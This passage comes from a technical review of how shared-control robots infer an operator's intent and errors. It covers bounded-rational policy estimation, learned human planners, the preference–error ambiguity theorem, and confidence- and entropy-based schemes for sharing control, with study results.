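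*Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan, 2026) applies this to machines with more complicated dynamics. Before the interaction, the algorithm alternates between the two sides as in the pushing example and stores five human policies, one for each level. During the interaction, the robot estimates which of these policies the operator resembles.

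It does this without measuring the operator's commands. Every fraction of a second, the robot notes how the machine actually moved. It then simulates how the machine would have moved from the same starting point, with the same robot action, if the operator had followed each stored policy $j$. The gap between the real and simulated motion over the interval is the residual, $\rho^j$. The robot adds each new residual to a running total:

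$$\mathcal{R}^j_{\ell} = \lambda\,\mathcal{R}^j_{\ell-1} + \rho^j_{\ell}$$

Here λ is a forgetting factor, unrelated to the loss aversion in prospect theory. Values below 1 would let old evidence fade, but the experiments used 1, so the robot forgot nothing. A softmax turns the totals into probabilities:

$$p^j_{\ell} = \frac{\exp(-\kappa\,\mathcal{R}^j_{\ell})}{\sum_q \exp(-\kappa\,\mathcal{R}^q_{\ell})}$$

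This has the same form as the noisy-rational model, but κ sets how strongly the robot favours the policies that fit best, not how reliable the operator is. With κ = 1, a policy whose total error is 1 lower than another's is about 2.7 times as probable.

Finally, the robot chooses the action with the lowest expected cost over all five policies, counting the next interval and an estimate of the cost after it. An earlier driver-assistance method by Wu and colleagues responded only to the most likely level. When the estimate of later costs is quadratic, the new method has an exact formula for the best action, so the robot doesn't need to search for it. The action then depends only on the average of the five predicted commands. The robot would give the same help to an operator who was certain to push moderately as to one who might push hard or not at all. It therefore takes account of the whole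 distribution but is no more careful when it is unsure.

### What the simulations measured

Ascencio Trejo and colleagues tested the method on two simulated systems. One was a mathematical benchmark with four variables that the operator and robot both tried to bring to zero. The other was a two-jointed arm, where the operator pushed on the tip and the robot turned the joints. The operators were also simulated, and at each interval they picked one of the five stored policies at random, in proportions that the robot had to estimate.

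The researchers measured the estimation error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the estimated proportions are exactly right. The robot started by giving each level a probability of 20%:

| Simulated operator | Benchmark at 0, 0.5 and 8 s | Arm at 0, 10 and 60 s |
|---|---|---|
| Resembling the equilibrium policy | 0.428, 0.092, 0.042 | 0.409, 0.215, 0.156 |
| Mostly level 3 | 0.471, 0.180, 0.002 | 0.946, 0.602, 0.476 |
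| Mostly level 5 | 0.437, 0.093, 0.036 | 0.569, 0.337, 0.248 |

The error fell in every case, and the robot identified the most common level each time. On the arm, though, its estimates stayed far from the true proportions. When an operator used the level-3 policy 83% of the time, the robot's estimate was 36% after a minute, which is much longer than it takes to pick up a cup. The test was also easy, because the researchers had generated the true proportions with a softmax of accumulated differences between the stored policies' commands, which is very similar to the formula the robot used.

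To evaluate the help itself, the researchers compared three ways of using the same estimate. One baseline used the stored robot policy that answers the most likely human level. The other averaged all the stored robot policies, weighted by the estimated probabilities. The costs combine distance from the goal with effort:

| Robot's response | Benchmark cost | Robot effort | Operator effort | Arm cost |
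|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole distribution | 112.42 | 25.79 | 67.56 | 11.10 |
| Most likely level | 187.62 | 182.03 | 64.91 | 977,500 |
| Weighted average | 155.05 | 122.04 | 62.47 | 221,110 |

On the benchmark, the new response had a 40.1% lower cost than answering the most likely level and a 27.5% lower cost than averaging. But it left the operator with 4% more work than the first baseline and 8% more than the second, which makes the lower cost a questionable benefit in a machine for people with weak muscles. The comparison also comes from a single starting state. The researchers ran the new method from 50 others, where its average cost was 91.7 with a standard deviation of 53.5, but did not report the baselines' costs there.

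The differences on the arm are too large to be explained by a better understanding of the operator. The baselines reached the goal, but they drove the arm so aggressively that their costs were about 20,000 and 88,000 times as high. This suggests the stored robot policies worked badly on that system, regardless of who was operating it. More importantly, all three responses used the same estimate of the operator's level, so the study can't show whether estimating the level is better than assuming a perfectly rational operator or a noisy one.

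The method also assumes that the robot already knows the goal and that the goal stays fixed. It estimates how the operator reasons about the robot, but not what the operator wants. Ascencio Trejo and colleagues say that handling uncertainty about intent would require more computation and possibly new policies.

The method also cannot identify behaviour outside its bank of policies. The five probabilities always add up to one, so an operator with a tremor, a skewed joystick or a three-move horizon would still be classified as some mixture of levels 1 to 5. The robot would then adjust its help to a theory about what the operator expects from it, even if the real problem was a tremor.

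## Learning human error from data and telling it apart from preference

A robot can recognise only the kinds of error that a researcher thought of in advance, however many biases or stored policies it has. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A robot that modelled only hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that they could do it again.

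The robot can instead learn from data how people err. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) takes a small step towards this by keeping the noisy-rational formula but replacing the fixed β with a learned function of the state, β(s). This function can represent an operator who is reliable in open space and erratic next to a shelf. Like a single β, it doesn't capture which way the operator errs at the shelf. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which concerns people who rate chatbot answers, makes a related criticism of methods that adjust β to the situation, which is that a bias can also depend on the answer being judged.

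### Habits as whole policies

People tend to repeat their choices. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, imagine someone who walks to work by route A four days in a row, although route B is shorter. If the robot already knows the destination and the value of each route, the noisy-rational model predicts route B on the fifth day as confidently as on the first, because it treats the four walks as unrelated errors.

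Laidlaw and Dragan instead assume that the person chooses a whole policy, and that better policies are exponentially more likely:

$$p(\pi) \;\propto\; \exp\big(\beta\, J(\pi)\big)$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the total reward that someone following policy $\pi$ can expect. Each observed action changes the probabilities of the policies by Bayes' rule, and the next prediction averages over them:

$$P(u_t \mid s_1,u_1,\ldots,s_t) = \int \pi(u_t \mid s_t)\; p(\pi \mid s_1,u_1,\ldots,s_{t-1},u_{t-1})\; d\pi$$

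The model also needs a starting weight for each policy, independent of rewards. Laidlaw and Dragan chose weights that favour policies which nearly always take the same action in the same state.

Suppose an operator can steer an arm around a kettle on the left or the right, and the reward for going left is 2 lower. With β = 1, the noisy-rational model gives a 12% probability of going left, however often the operator has done so before. In a simple version of the policy model, with Laidlaw and Dragan's starting weights and each policy scored by its average reward per trip, this probability starts at 20%. It rises to 71% after one trip on the left and to 93% after four.

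With the skewed joystick that sends 6 of every 10 pushes toward the wrong cup, the noisy-rational robot was 98% sure of the wrong cup after 10 pushes. By the same arithmetic, a robot that scores policies by average reward per push is about 60% sure of the wrong cup after 10 pushes and still about 60% sure after 100, because it treats all the pushes as signs of a single habit. But this robot can never be more than 88% sure of the right cup, even if the operator pushes toward it every time. Scoring policies over longer stretches would raise both the 60% and the 88%. Laidlaw and Dragan did not test the model on inferring what people want, leaving that to later work.

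Realistic tasks have too many policies to list. Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network that takes the state and a string of random numbers, and each string produces a different policy. The training rewards the network for policies that do well and for policies that differ from one another. To make predictions, they drew 50,000 policies from the network, recorded one round of play with each, and trained a second network to predict the next action from everything before it. This requires a simulator and a known reward function, but no human data.

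The predictions were tested on recordings of real people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup. The recordings covered three kitchen layouts, and each round lasted about three minutes. The noisy-rational model predicted the players' actions no better than random guessing. The policy model predicted them nearly as well as a model trained to imitate recordings of other players.

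The comparison with random guessing makes the noisy-rational model look worse than it is. Most of the recorded actions were pauses, and a model can score well by predicting a pause every time. When Laidlaw and Dragan excluded the pauses, the noisy-rational model did better, although the other two models still outperformed it. The policy model predicted the right action slightly less often than the imitation model.

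They then trained robot partners to work with each human model, and tested these partners with a simulated player that imitated real recordings, for 1,000 rounds from each starting arrangement. Partners trained on the policy model scored consistently higher than those trained on the noisy-rational model in all three kitchens. Partners that could remember the player's earlier actions did about as well as those that couldn't, so the gain can't have come from recognising an individual's habits during play. It may have come from training with a wider variety of players.

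More recent evidence from real partners also favours predicting what people will do. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an Overcooked agent whose decision rules come from a language model. One version predicts its partner's behaviour and bases its own actions on the prediction. When a soup is ready, for example, it can expect the person to deliver it and start on the next pot itself. With human partners, this version had the highest average score in all five kitchens, and its lead over two reduced versions was significant in most comparisons. The players in these studies control separate characters and share a known goal, so the results don't show that such predictions reveal an operator's intent.

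### Imitation combined with planning

Imitation needs no theory of human error, since the model learns which actions people take in which states. Its weakness is that small mistakes accumulate and can carry the model into situations that nobody recorded, where it has little data to guide it.

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, compared eight human models in a game based on Minecraft. A person builds a house from a plan, and an assistant that can't see the plan tries to help. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible plans, so the assistant can't keep a list of goals as a robot with three cups can. The researchers recorded five people in 18 rounds. They trained two models to maximise reward, three to imitate the recordings, and three to plan ahead while staying close to the imitated behaviour. The best imitation and combined models learned from all 18 rounds:

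| Human model | Prediction error on people building alone | House completed in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, approximately noisy-rational | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward, with search | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The error measures, on a logarithmic scale, how low a probability the model assigned to people's real actions. If the logarithms are natural, 1.89 corresponds to a typical probability of 15% and 12.23 to about five in a million. The reward-based models built much faster than people and predicted their actions badly. The imitation model predicted individual actions best but fell behind over a whole house, and adding planning mostly corrected this.

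Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant with the combined model and tested it with real people, who had to place or break significantly fewer blocks than when they built alone (p < 0.05). Participants rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human helper. But the assistants trained with the other seven human models were tested only with simulated people, so we can't tell from the study how much of this assistant's success with real people came from the human model.

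The five recorded players could also see the plan they were building from. The researchers had it too, so they could tell a misplaced block from an intended one. A robot arm in somebody's kitchen has no such plan to compare with what the person does.

### Learning how the operator plans

To infer an unknown reward function, a robot must predict how the person would act under many rewards, including ones it has never seen them pursue. Shah and colleagues call this the person's planner, a function that takes a description of the surroundings and a reward function and returns a policy. They tried to learn the planner from behaviour.

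They represented the planner with a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers approximate Bellman updates using adjustable numbers. Training can adjust these numbers to reproduce any distortion in the person's planning. The robot can then hold the planner fixed and adjust the reward function until the predicted behaviour matches what the person did.

Both of their methods assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. The first also needs the reward function for some of those tasks. It learns the planner on them, then uses it to infer the rewards in the remaining tasks. The second needs no known rewards but assumes that people are close to perfect. It starts with a planner trained on simulated perfect behaviour, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together.

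All the people in the tests were simulated. There were six kinds: perfect planners, naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, short-sighted planners, and planners who were over- or underconfident that their moves would work. Each kind came in one version that always took what seemed the best action and another that chose noisily. They moved around grids with 14 squares on each side, seven of which carried rewards. Each method received 8,000 examples of behaviour, and the first method knew the rewards for 7,000 of them. Shah and colleagues then planned perfectly for each inferred reward function and measured how much of the greatest possible true reward this earned:

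| How the robot modelled the person | Six kinds without noise | Six kinds with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assuming perfect choice | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Network, assuming noisy rationality | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Learned, some rewards known | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Learned, starting from near-perfection | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Exact planning, nothing learned | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

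On average, learning the planner scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher than assuming noisy rationality. The gains were largest for noisy hyperbolic discounters. For the naive discounters among them, knowing some of the rewards raised the score from 77.3% to 98.5%.

Shah and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the network's inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning. When they replaced the network with an exact calculation that made no allowance for bias, the score rose to 95.8% for people without noise and was 96.1% even for the naive discounters. A robot could do well on these grids by working out which square was best, without understanding the route the person took. The exact calculation did much worse with noisy people, presumably because it assumed nearly perfect choices. In these tests, therefore, a correct assumption about random error mattered at least as much as exact planning.

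The second method depends heavily on its starting point. Without the initial training on perfect behaviour, its average score fell from 86.4% to 2.6%, making it almost useless for working out what people wanted. Yet the planner and rewards learned this way predicted behaviour better. When the researchers moved the walls but left the rewards in place, this version predicted 72.4% of a perfect planner's actions, compared with 63.6% for the version with the initial training.

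### Three explanations of the same commands

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that a robot can't tell a person's errors from their preferences just by using better algorithms or more data. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$ that turns it into a policy. A pair fits the person if $p(R) = \pi$, where $\pi$ is the person's real policy. Even if the robot knows exactly what the person would do in every state, every possible reward function belongs to some pair that fits, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and returns $\pi$.

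Suppose an operator with two cups on the table always pushes toward cup B. At least three explanations fit:

- The operator wants B and always chooses the best command. This is the pair $(p, R)$.
- The operator wants to avoid B and always chooses the worst command. This is the pair $(-p, -R)$, where $-p$ is the planner that does for any reward what $p$ would do for its negative. The two minus signs cancel, so $(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$.
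- The operator wants nothing and follows the rule "push toward B". The reward function is zero everywhere, and the planner always returns the same policy.

Since all three explanations predict the same commands with the same confidence, Bayes' rule never changes their relative probabilities. If the robot starts by giving the first explanation 98% and the others 1% each, those probabilities will be the same after a million pushes. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this with two theories of gravity that make identical predictions. It makes no practical difference which theory a physicist uses, but the robot should help toward B if the first explanation is right, away from B if the second is, and not at all if the third is.

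Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the robot does, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under at least one reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

The second and third explanations are absurd as psychology, but they describe ordinary joystick faults. If the stick is mounted backwards, an operator who wants A sends exactly the same commands as an operator with a normal stick who wants B. A worn stick that drifts to one side sends steady commands that nobody intends.

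The usual ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning is less serious than the one Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Doubling every reward changes neither a perfectly rational person's behaviour nor which outcomes they prefer. When several different preferences fit that person's behaviour, watching them in more varied surroundings can narrow the possibilities. Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity remains in every setting, because the robot also doesn't know the planner, which is how the person turns preferences into actions.

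### Why simplicity does not help

When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself. The third explanation consists of the policy and an instruction to ignore rewards, so it is about as simple as any explanation that fits can be.

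Another very simple pair combines a reward function that assigns 1 to whatever the person does in each state and 0 to everything else with a planner that chooses the action with the largest immediate reward. Under this explanation the person never errs, so a robot that adopted it would treat an operator's tremor as something the operator wanted.

Armstrong and Mindermann can show that simplicity picks the wrong explanation only if the right one is more complicated. They argue for this but don't prove it. Their example is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes what people will pay. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a correct account of human planning would have to include many such details.

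This step is open to doubt. If a person's preferences and reasoning produce their behaviour, describing them might also be the shortest way to describe the behaviour. But simplicity would still not separate the first explanation from the second, which differs only by two minus signs, and the programming language determines which of the two needs the extra symbols. Armstrong and Mindermann also considered measures that count a program's running time, but these don't solve the problem either.

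### Tasks with known goals

People often agree when they judge one another's aims and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone, and call these normative assumptions. A shared-control robot also needs normative assumptions, and the safest ones come from situations where somebody already knows the goal.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine used such tasks to recover operators' beliefs about the controls, but the tasks also work for other errors. Suppose a therapist asks the operator with the skewed joystick to aim for each cup in turn, and 85% of the pushes go toward A when A is the target, while 60% still do when the target is B. If the robot uses these figures as its likelihoods and later sees 6 of 10 pushes go toward A, it gives B a probability of 86% instead of favouring A. The test would also reveal a joystick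 mounted back to front.

The robot has to assume that the operator was trying to do what the therapist asked, which is usually reasonable. Assuming that the operator will make the same errors later is riskier. Shah and colleagues expect people to have different biases in different tasks, and an operator's strength and control can change from day to day. Their method also learned from 7,000 examples with known rewards, far more than any therapist could collect from one person. With two or three visible cups, the robot needs only a few error rates instead of a complete planner. Known-goal tasks are therefore much more practical for choosing a target than for learning how someone likes to be fed.

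### Assuming that people are roughly competent

Assuming that operators are competent rules out the possibility that they always do the opposite of what they want, or that they want nothing. Armstrong and Mindermann described an early version of Shah and colleagues' second method as a promising first attempt at using this assumption. The second method drops to 2.6% without its competent starting point, which shows how much the assumption contributes.

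In most shared-control systems, this assumption enters through the list of goals an engineer gives the robot. A list that contains only "wants cup A" and "wants cup B" leaves out "wants to avoid B", and under the noisy-rational model, pushes toward a cup count as evidence of wanting it. This works when an operator's commands usually point the right way, but it fails with the skewed joystick, and that kind of fault is most likely among people with severe impairments.

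A weaker version assumes only that people become competent. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a robot that watches someone who is still learning a task. They consider two kinds of learner: those whose average shortfall from the best fixed strategy shrinks to zero, and those whose behaviour approaches the noisy-rational model over time. For each kind, they prove that some algorithms can infer the reward function with guaranteed accuracy and that other algorithms can't. The assumption suits a beginner whose early mistakes fade with practice, but not someone whose tremor is getting worse or who can't push the stick to the right however long they practise.

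### Combining several kinds of evidence

Someone who can't hold a cup level with a joystick may still be able to look at two recordings and choose the one with the level cup. That choice doesn't depend on joystick skill, so it can show that the tilt came from inability rather than preference.

Such choices need their own human model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) compares two, using real people's choices between short stretches of behaviour. In the first model, people prefer the stretch with more total reward. In the second, they prefer the stretch that is closer to the best possible behaviour. Under the first model, adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change comparisons between stretches of equal length, so the robot can't learn that amount from them. The amount can matter a great deal, because an operator who gains a little reward at every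 step has a reason never to finish. The researchers reduced this ambiguity by adding 50 artificial comparisons to each set of human ones. The second model didn't have this problem, so how much the robot can learn from the same choices depends on which human model it uses.

The theorem still applies when there are more kinds of evidence, because answering a question is also behaviour. A person who wants to avoid B but does the opposite of what they want will also choose the wrong recording. However, the extra evidence can make ordinary faults easier to find. A reversed joystick affects steering but not spoken answers, so a conflict between the two suggests that the joystick is at fault.

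Armstrong and Mindermann suggest using another kind of evidence, how a person reached a decision. In their example, Alice calls a bet at poker. She may want the money and have judged from her cards that she will win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing, and have judged from his confident manner that he has the better hand. Her action is the same either way, but the information she relied on differs. Similarly, a robot might check which cup its operator looked at before they moved. It would still need to know what a glance means, just as an observer of Alice's thoughts would need to know which were about the cards.

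### Asking what counts as a mistake

The operator can also tell the robot that a command was a mistake. If the robot assumes that people usually tell the truth about their mistakes, "I meant the other cup" lets it distinguish an error from a preference, which it could not do from joystick data alone. Corrections can also reveal mistakes without words. In Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft study, when a person broke one or two blocks that the assistant had placed wrongly, the assistant often removed the other wrong blocks too.

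Judgements about more complicated decisions are less stable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky in which people disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. They also cite findings that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and that the order of questions affected what people said they valued. People also tend to overlook their own biases. An operator who can reliably report a slip of the hand a second later may not know that they always approach mugs from the wrong side.

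In shared control, the robot has good ways to find out which of a few visible objects the operator wants, but learning how they want the task done is much harder. Suppose an operator always carries a cup at a slight tilt. The robot can ask them to keep it level once. If the cup still tilts, they probably lack the control to keep it level. If they manage it, the tilt on other days could be a preference, or carelessness that they would be glad to have corrected.

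## Limiting what a robot does when it is unsure of a person's intent

No list of goals covers everything an operator might want, and every model of human behavior leaves out some of the ways people err. A robot can't fix its model in the middle of a reach, but it can check how well the model predicts the operator's commands and leave more of the steering to the operator when the predictions are poor.

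### Confidence that changes from moment to moment

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) developed this idea in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* for a small quadcopter flying through a room where somebody is walking. The quadcopter's model assumes that the person will walk straight to a known spot. If the person swerves around a coffee spill that the quadcopter can't detect, the model's predictions will be wrong, and relying on them could cause a collision.

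Most researchers treat β as a property of the person. Fisac and colleagues treat it as a measure of how well the robot's model explains what the person is doing at that moment. Someone who swerves around a spill is behaving sensibly, but the model can't account for it, so β should fall. The robot considers about ten values of β and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule after each action:

$$b_{t+1}(\beta) \;\propto\; P(u_t \mid s_t, g; \beta)\; b_t(\beta)$$

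Between observations, the robot also makes the probabilities slightly more even. Older evidence then counts for less, and confidence can recover once the person is past the spill.

Suppose the robot considers only β = 1 and β = 0.1, starts with a probability of 50% for each, and gives a wrong step a Q-value 2 lower than a right one. One wrong step cuts the probability of β = 1 to 21%, and a second cuts it to 7%. If the first step had been right, the probability would have risen only to 62%, so in this example confidence falls faster than it rises.

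When β is low, the person's predicted positions spread across the room. The quadcopter accepts only plans with a predicted collision risk of 1% or less, so it stays further away from the person. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) uses the same kind of update with two levels of confidence, high and low.

A quadcopter that is unsure what a person intends can keep its distance. A shared-control robot moves the same arm as the operator, so the cautious option is to hand back control, sometimes to a person who needed help because they steer badly.

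### When no known goal fits

*Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) extended this use of β to shared control so that a robot could detect when the operator's goal is missing from its list.

The probability of the most likely goal can't show that the operator wants something the robot doesn't know about, because the probabilities of the known goals have to add up to one. Suppose the robot knows about cups A and B, but the operator is reaching for a spoon. Someone who wanted A might have a one-in-a-million chance of sending the same commands, and someone who wanted B a one-in-a-billion chance. Rescaling these chances to add up to one gives A a probability of 99.9%. When Zurek and colleagues gave their system a perfect path to an unlisted goal, the probability of one listed goal quickly rose to nearly 100%. A robot that shared control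 according to that probability would have left the operator with no control.

Their alternative fits a separate β to each known intent θ. Each intent has its own cost function, and the robot calculates how much cost the operator has wasted if θ is what they want:

$$\Delta_\theta = c_{\text{past}} + c_{\text{rest}} - c_{\text{best}}$$

The first term is the cost of the path so far, the second is the cost of the best way to finish from here, and the third is the cost of the best path from the start. Under the noisy-rational model, and with a standard approximation, the likelihood of the path so far is proportional to $\beta^{tk/2}e^{-\beta\Delta_\theta}$. Here $t$ is the number of time steps and $k$ the number of dimensions in each action. Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives the best-fitting value:

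$$\hat\beta_\theta = \frac{tk}{2\,\Delta_\theta}$$

Zurek and colleagues add a constant to $\Delta_\theta$, which corresponds to assuming in advance that very high values of β are unlikely. Perfect steering would otherwise produce an infinite β, but the constant makes confidence build up gradually.

The robot then blends its motion with the operator's. For the most likely intent, $\theta^*$, the operator's share of control is

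$$\min\big(1,\; 1/\hat\beta_{\theta^*}\big)$$

If the actions have three dimensions and the robot updates its estimate twice a second, $tk$ is 30 after five seconds. If the wasted cost, including the constant, is then 5, β is 3 and the operator has a third of the control. If the wasted cost is 30, β is 0.5 and the operator has full control. Because β depends on the scale of the costs, the choice of scale also affects how readily the robot helps.

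If β is below a threshold for every known intent, the robot concludes that the operator's intent is missing from its list and asks for demonstrations. It learns a new cost function from them, using a neural-network version of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, and adds it to the list. A cost function can describe a whole movement, so the new intent can be a skill such as pouring as well as a place to reach.

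Eleven people, most with a technical background, tested the method by steering a seven-jointed arm with a keyboard. The arm was simulated because the pandemic ruled out using a real one. Participants reached for a listed goal and an unlisted one, and poured from a cup at an unlisted location. The study compared the method with no assistance and with a blending system that fixed β at 1 and helped more as the arm neared the predicted goal.

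On the task with a listed goal, the new method required fewer key presses than no assistance (p < 0.0001) and brought the arm closer to the intended path (p = 0.0013). It did about as well as blending. On the two unlisted tasks, before the robot had learned anything, the new method required less effort than blending (p = 0.0005) and produced smaller errors (p = 0.005). Its results there were almost identical to those with no assistance, so its advantage over blending came entirely from not interfering. The blending system treated people's paths as attempts to reach a nearby listed goal, and people had to work against its assistance.

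After five demonstrations of each new task, participants pressed significantly fewer keys than when they steered unaided (p < 0.0001). The learned help was most useful for pouring. For the new goal, it saved effort but did not make the movement smoother or more accurate.

On the pouring task, the blending system produced smoother motion on average than the other methods. This average is misleading, because the motion was apparently smoother because the system pulled people to the wrong place and stopped them from pouring.

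### A clumsy operator or a missing goal

The skewed joystick sends 6 of every 10 pushes toward the wrong cup, A. If the robot fits β to these pushes instead of holding it at 1, the best value is 0.2 for A and zero for B. Neither cup explains the commands well, so under Zurek and colleagues' sharing rule the operator would keep full control and the robot would not pull the arm toward A.

But the robot still couldn't identify what was wrong, because an operator reaching for a spoon between the cups might send a similar mixture of pushes. Zurek and colleagues acknowledge the same ambiguity for random errors, since an extremely noisy operator who wants a listed goal can look like someone attempting a new task.

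Both consequences are bad for an operator with a severe tremor. The robot withdraws its help from a person who badly needs it, then asks them to demonstrate a task it has already learned. The demonstrations would also be shaky, and the robot might learn a cost function that treats the shaking as part of the task.

A robot could better distinguish a missing goal from tremor by comparing β with the operator's usual value, which Jain's robot fitted in a training task. A missing goal is a plausible explanation if β is normally 3 for this person and falls to 0.5, but tremor is more likely if β is always about 0.5. This comparison would fail on days when the operator's tremor was worse than usual.

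The study with eleven people gives little idea of how often such confusion would occur. A keyboard key is either pressed or not, so a shaking hand affects its input much less than a joystick's. Zurek and colleagues note that the simulator didn't reproduce the difficulty of steering a real robot arm.

### Sharing control by entropy

Other systems take the list of goals as complete and measure how undecided the robot is between them. The usual measure is the entropy of the robot's belief, divided by its largest possible value so that it runs from 0 to 1:

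$$\hat H = -\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} b(g_i)\log b(g_i)$$

When two goals each have a probability of 50%, the entropy $\hat H$ is 1. It falls slowly at first, to 0.72 at 80% and 20%, and then to 0.29 at 95% and 5%.

Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, use this number directly to divide control. Model predictive control means planning a short way ahead, carrying out the start of the plan and then planning again. Leaving out the gripper's orientation, the plan minimises

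$$\sum_{k}\Big[\hat H\,\lVert p_k - p_{h,k}\rVert^2 + (1-\hat H)\sum_i b(g_i)\,\lVert p_k - g_i\rVert^2\Big]$$

where $p_k$ is the gripper's planned position, $p_{h,k}$ is the position the operator's command calls for, and $g_i$ is the position of each goal. The plan also has to respect speed limits and keep clear of obstacles.

Suppose cup A is 20 cm to the left of the gripper and cup B is 20 cm to the right, and the operator commands the gripper to stay in the middle. If the robot gives each cup a probability of 50%, the goals have no weight and the robot does what the operator commands. If it gives B a probability of 95%, the operator's command has a weight of 0.29 and the goals have a combined weight of 0.71. The average position of the goals, weighted by probability, is 18 cm to the right, so the best compromise is about 13 cm to the right.

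If two equally likely cups were both ahead of the gripper, hindsight optimization would start moving it forward at once, while the entropy rule would leave all control to the operator until one cup became more likely. Entropy measures the robot's uncertainty about the goal, but the robot does not always need to identify the goal before it can help.

Dividing by the largest possible entropy also makes $\hat H$ small when only a few of the possible goals remain likely. With six possible goals and a tie between two of them, $\hat H$ is only 0.39. The robot's term then has a weight of 0.61 and pulls the gripper toward the midpoint between the two objects, even though the robot cannot tell which one the operator wants.

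Genua and colleagues tested the system with 20 people, who used a game controller to pick three items from a container with a real seven-jointed arm. The robot inferred the target from the joystick and from where people looked on the screen. It became 90% confident of a target after 2.6 seconds on average. The researchers compared it with two other model-predictive systems:

| System | Time per item | Distance travelled by gripper |
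|---|---|---|
| Entropy-based sharing | 4.4 s | 0.47 m |
| Help near a target specified in advance | 11.2 s | 0.84 m |
| Help toward all targets, weighted by distance | 24.7 s | 2.37 m |

All these differences were significant (p < 0.001). The system in the second row was slower even though it already knew the target, so better knowledge of the goal can't explain the entropy-based system's advantage. Most of that advantage probably came from starting to help earlier, because the system in the second row gave no help until the gripper was close.

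Participants' ratings of those two systems did not differ significantly. On a seven-point scale, their average rating for feeling in control was 5.65 with the entropy-based system and 5.80 with the other. The experiment doesn't show how much of the speed came from the entropy rule and how much from eye tracking, because the other systems did not infer a goal from gaze. Genua and colleagues plan a comparison with and without gaze.

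### Training inference and assistance together

Genua and colleagues fixed in advance how the robot's uncertainty should reduce its help. In *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026) instead trained a neural network to learn this relationship. Their system, BRACE, takes in the probability of each goal, the current state and features of the surroundings, such as nearby obstacles, and outputs the robot's share of control as a number between 0 and 1.

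BRACE infers a person's goal with a noisy-rational model that compares the direction and size of each push with the ideal push for each possible goal. Farhadi and colleagues fitted this model to 1,968 recorded cursor movements with known goals. On another 194 movements, it identified the goal 74.6% of the time after a quarter of the path and 91.2% of the time after half.

They then trained inference and assistance together, because an inference model can give accurate probabilities overall and still cause badly timed help, for example by making the robot back off in a narrow gap where a collision is likely. Joint training adjusts both the sharing rule and the goal inference in response to poor results. The system succeeded in 81.5% of trials when the inference model was frozen after its first training, 90.7% with joint training from scratch, and 94.9% with joint training that started from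 the already trained inference model.

The drawback is that training has also adjusted the goal probabilities to produce useful help, so they are no longer purely estimates of what the operator wants.

Farhadi and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the best amount of help decreases as entropy rises, but increases as the surroundings become more constrained. The second result follows almost directly from the assumption that help becomes more valuable in tighter spaces. The first depends on the assumption that any gain in certainty moves probability toward the true goal, so the proof doesn't cover a robot that becomes certain of the wrong cup, as happens with the skewed joystick.

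They also argue for using all the probabilities instead of only the most likely goal. Suppose the best share of control for the robot is 0.2 for a large glass and 0.8 for a small pill bottle, and the loss is the square of any error in the share. If the two goals are equally likely, a robot that picks one has an expected loss of 0.18, while a robot that uses the average share of 0.5 has an expected loss of 0.09. If the glass has a probability of 95%, picking the glass gives an expected loss of 0.018, and using the probability-weighted average of 0.23 gives 0.017. Using all the probabilities therefore helps mainly when the robot is unsure of the goal and the goals need different amounts of help.

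Twelve people used a game controller to steer a cursor to targets among obstacles under five conditions, in a counterbalanced order:

| Condition | Success | Time |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 72.1% | 8.4 s |
| Participant sets the amount of help | 86.8% | 4.5 s |
| Deep reinforcement learning method from 2018 | 89.8% | 5.6 s |
| Diffusion-based method that steps in when its action seems better | 92.5% | 5.1 s |
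| BRACE | 98.3% | 3.3 s |

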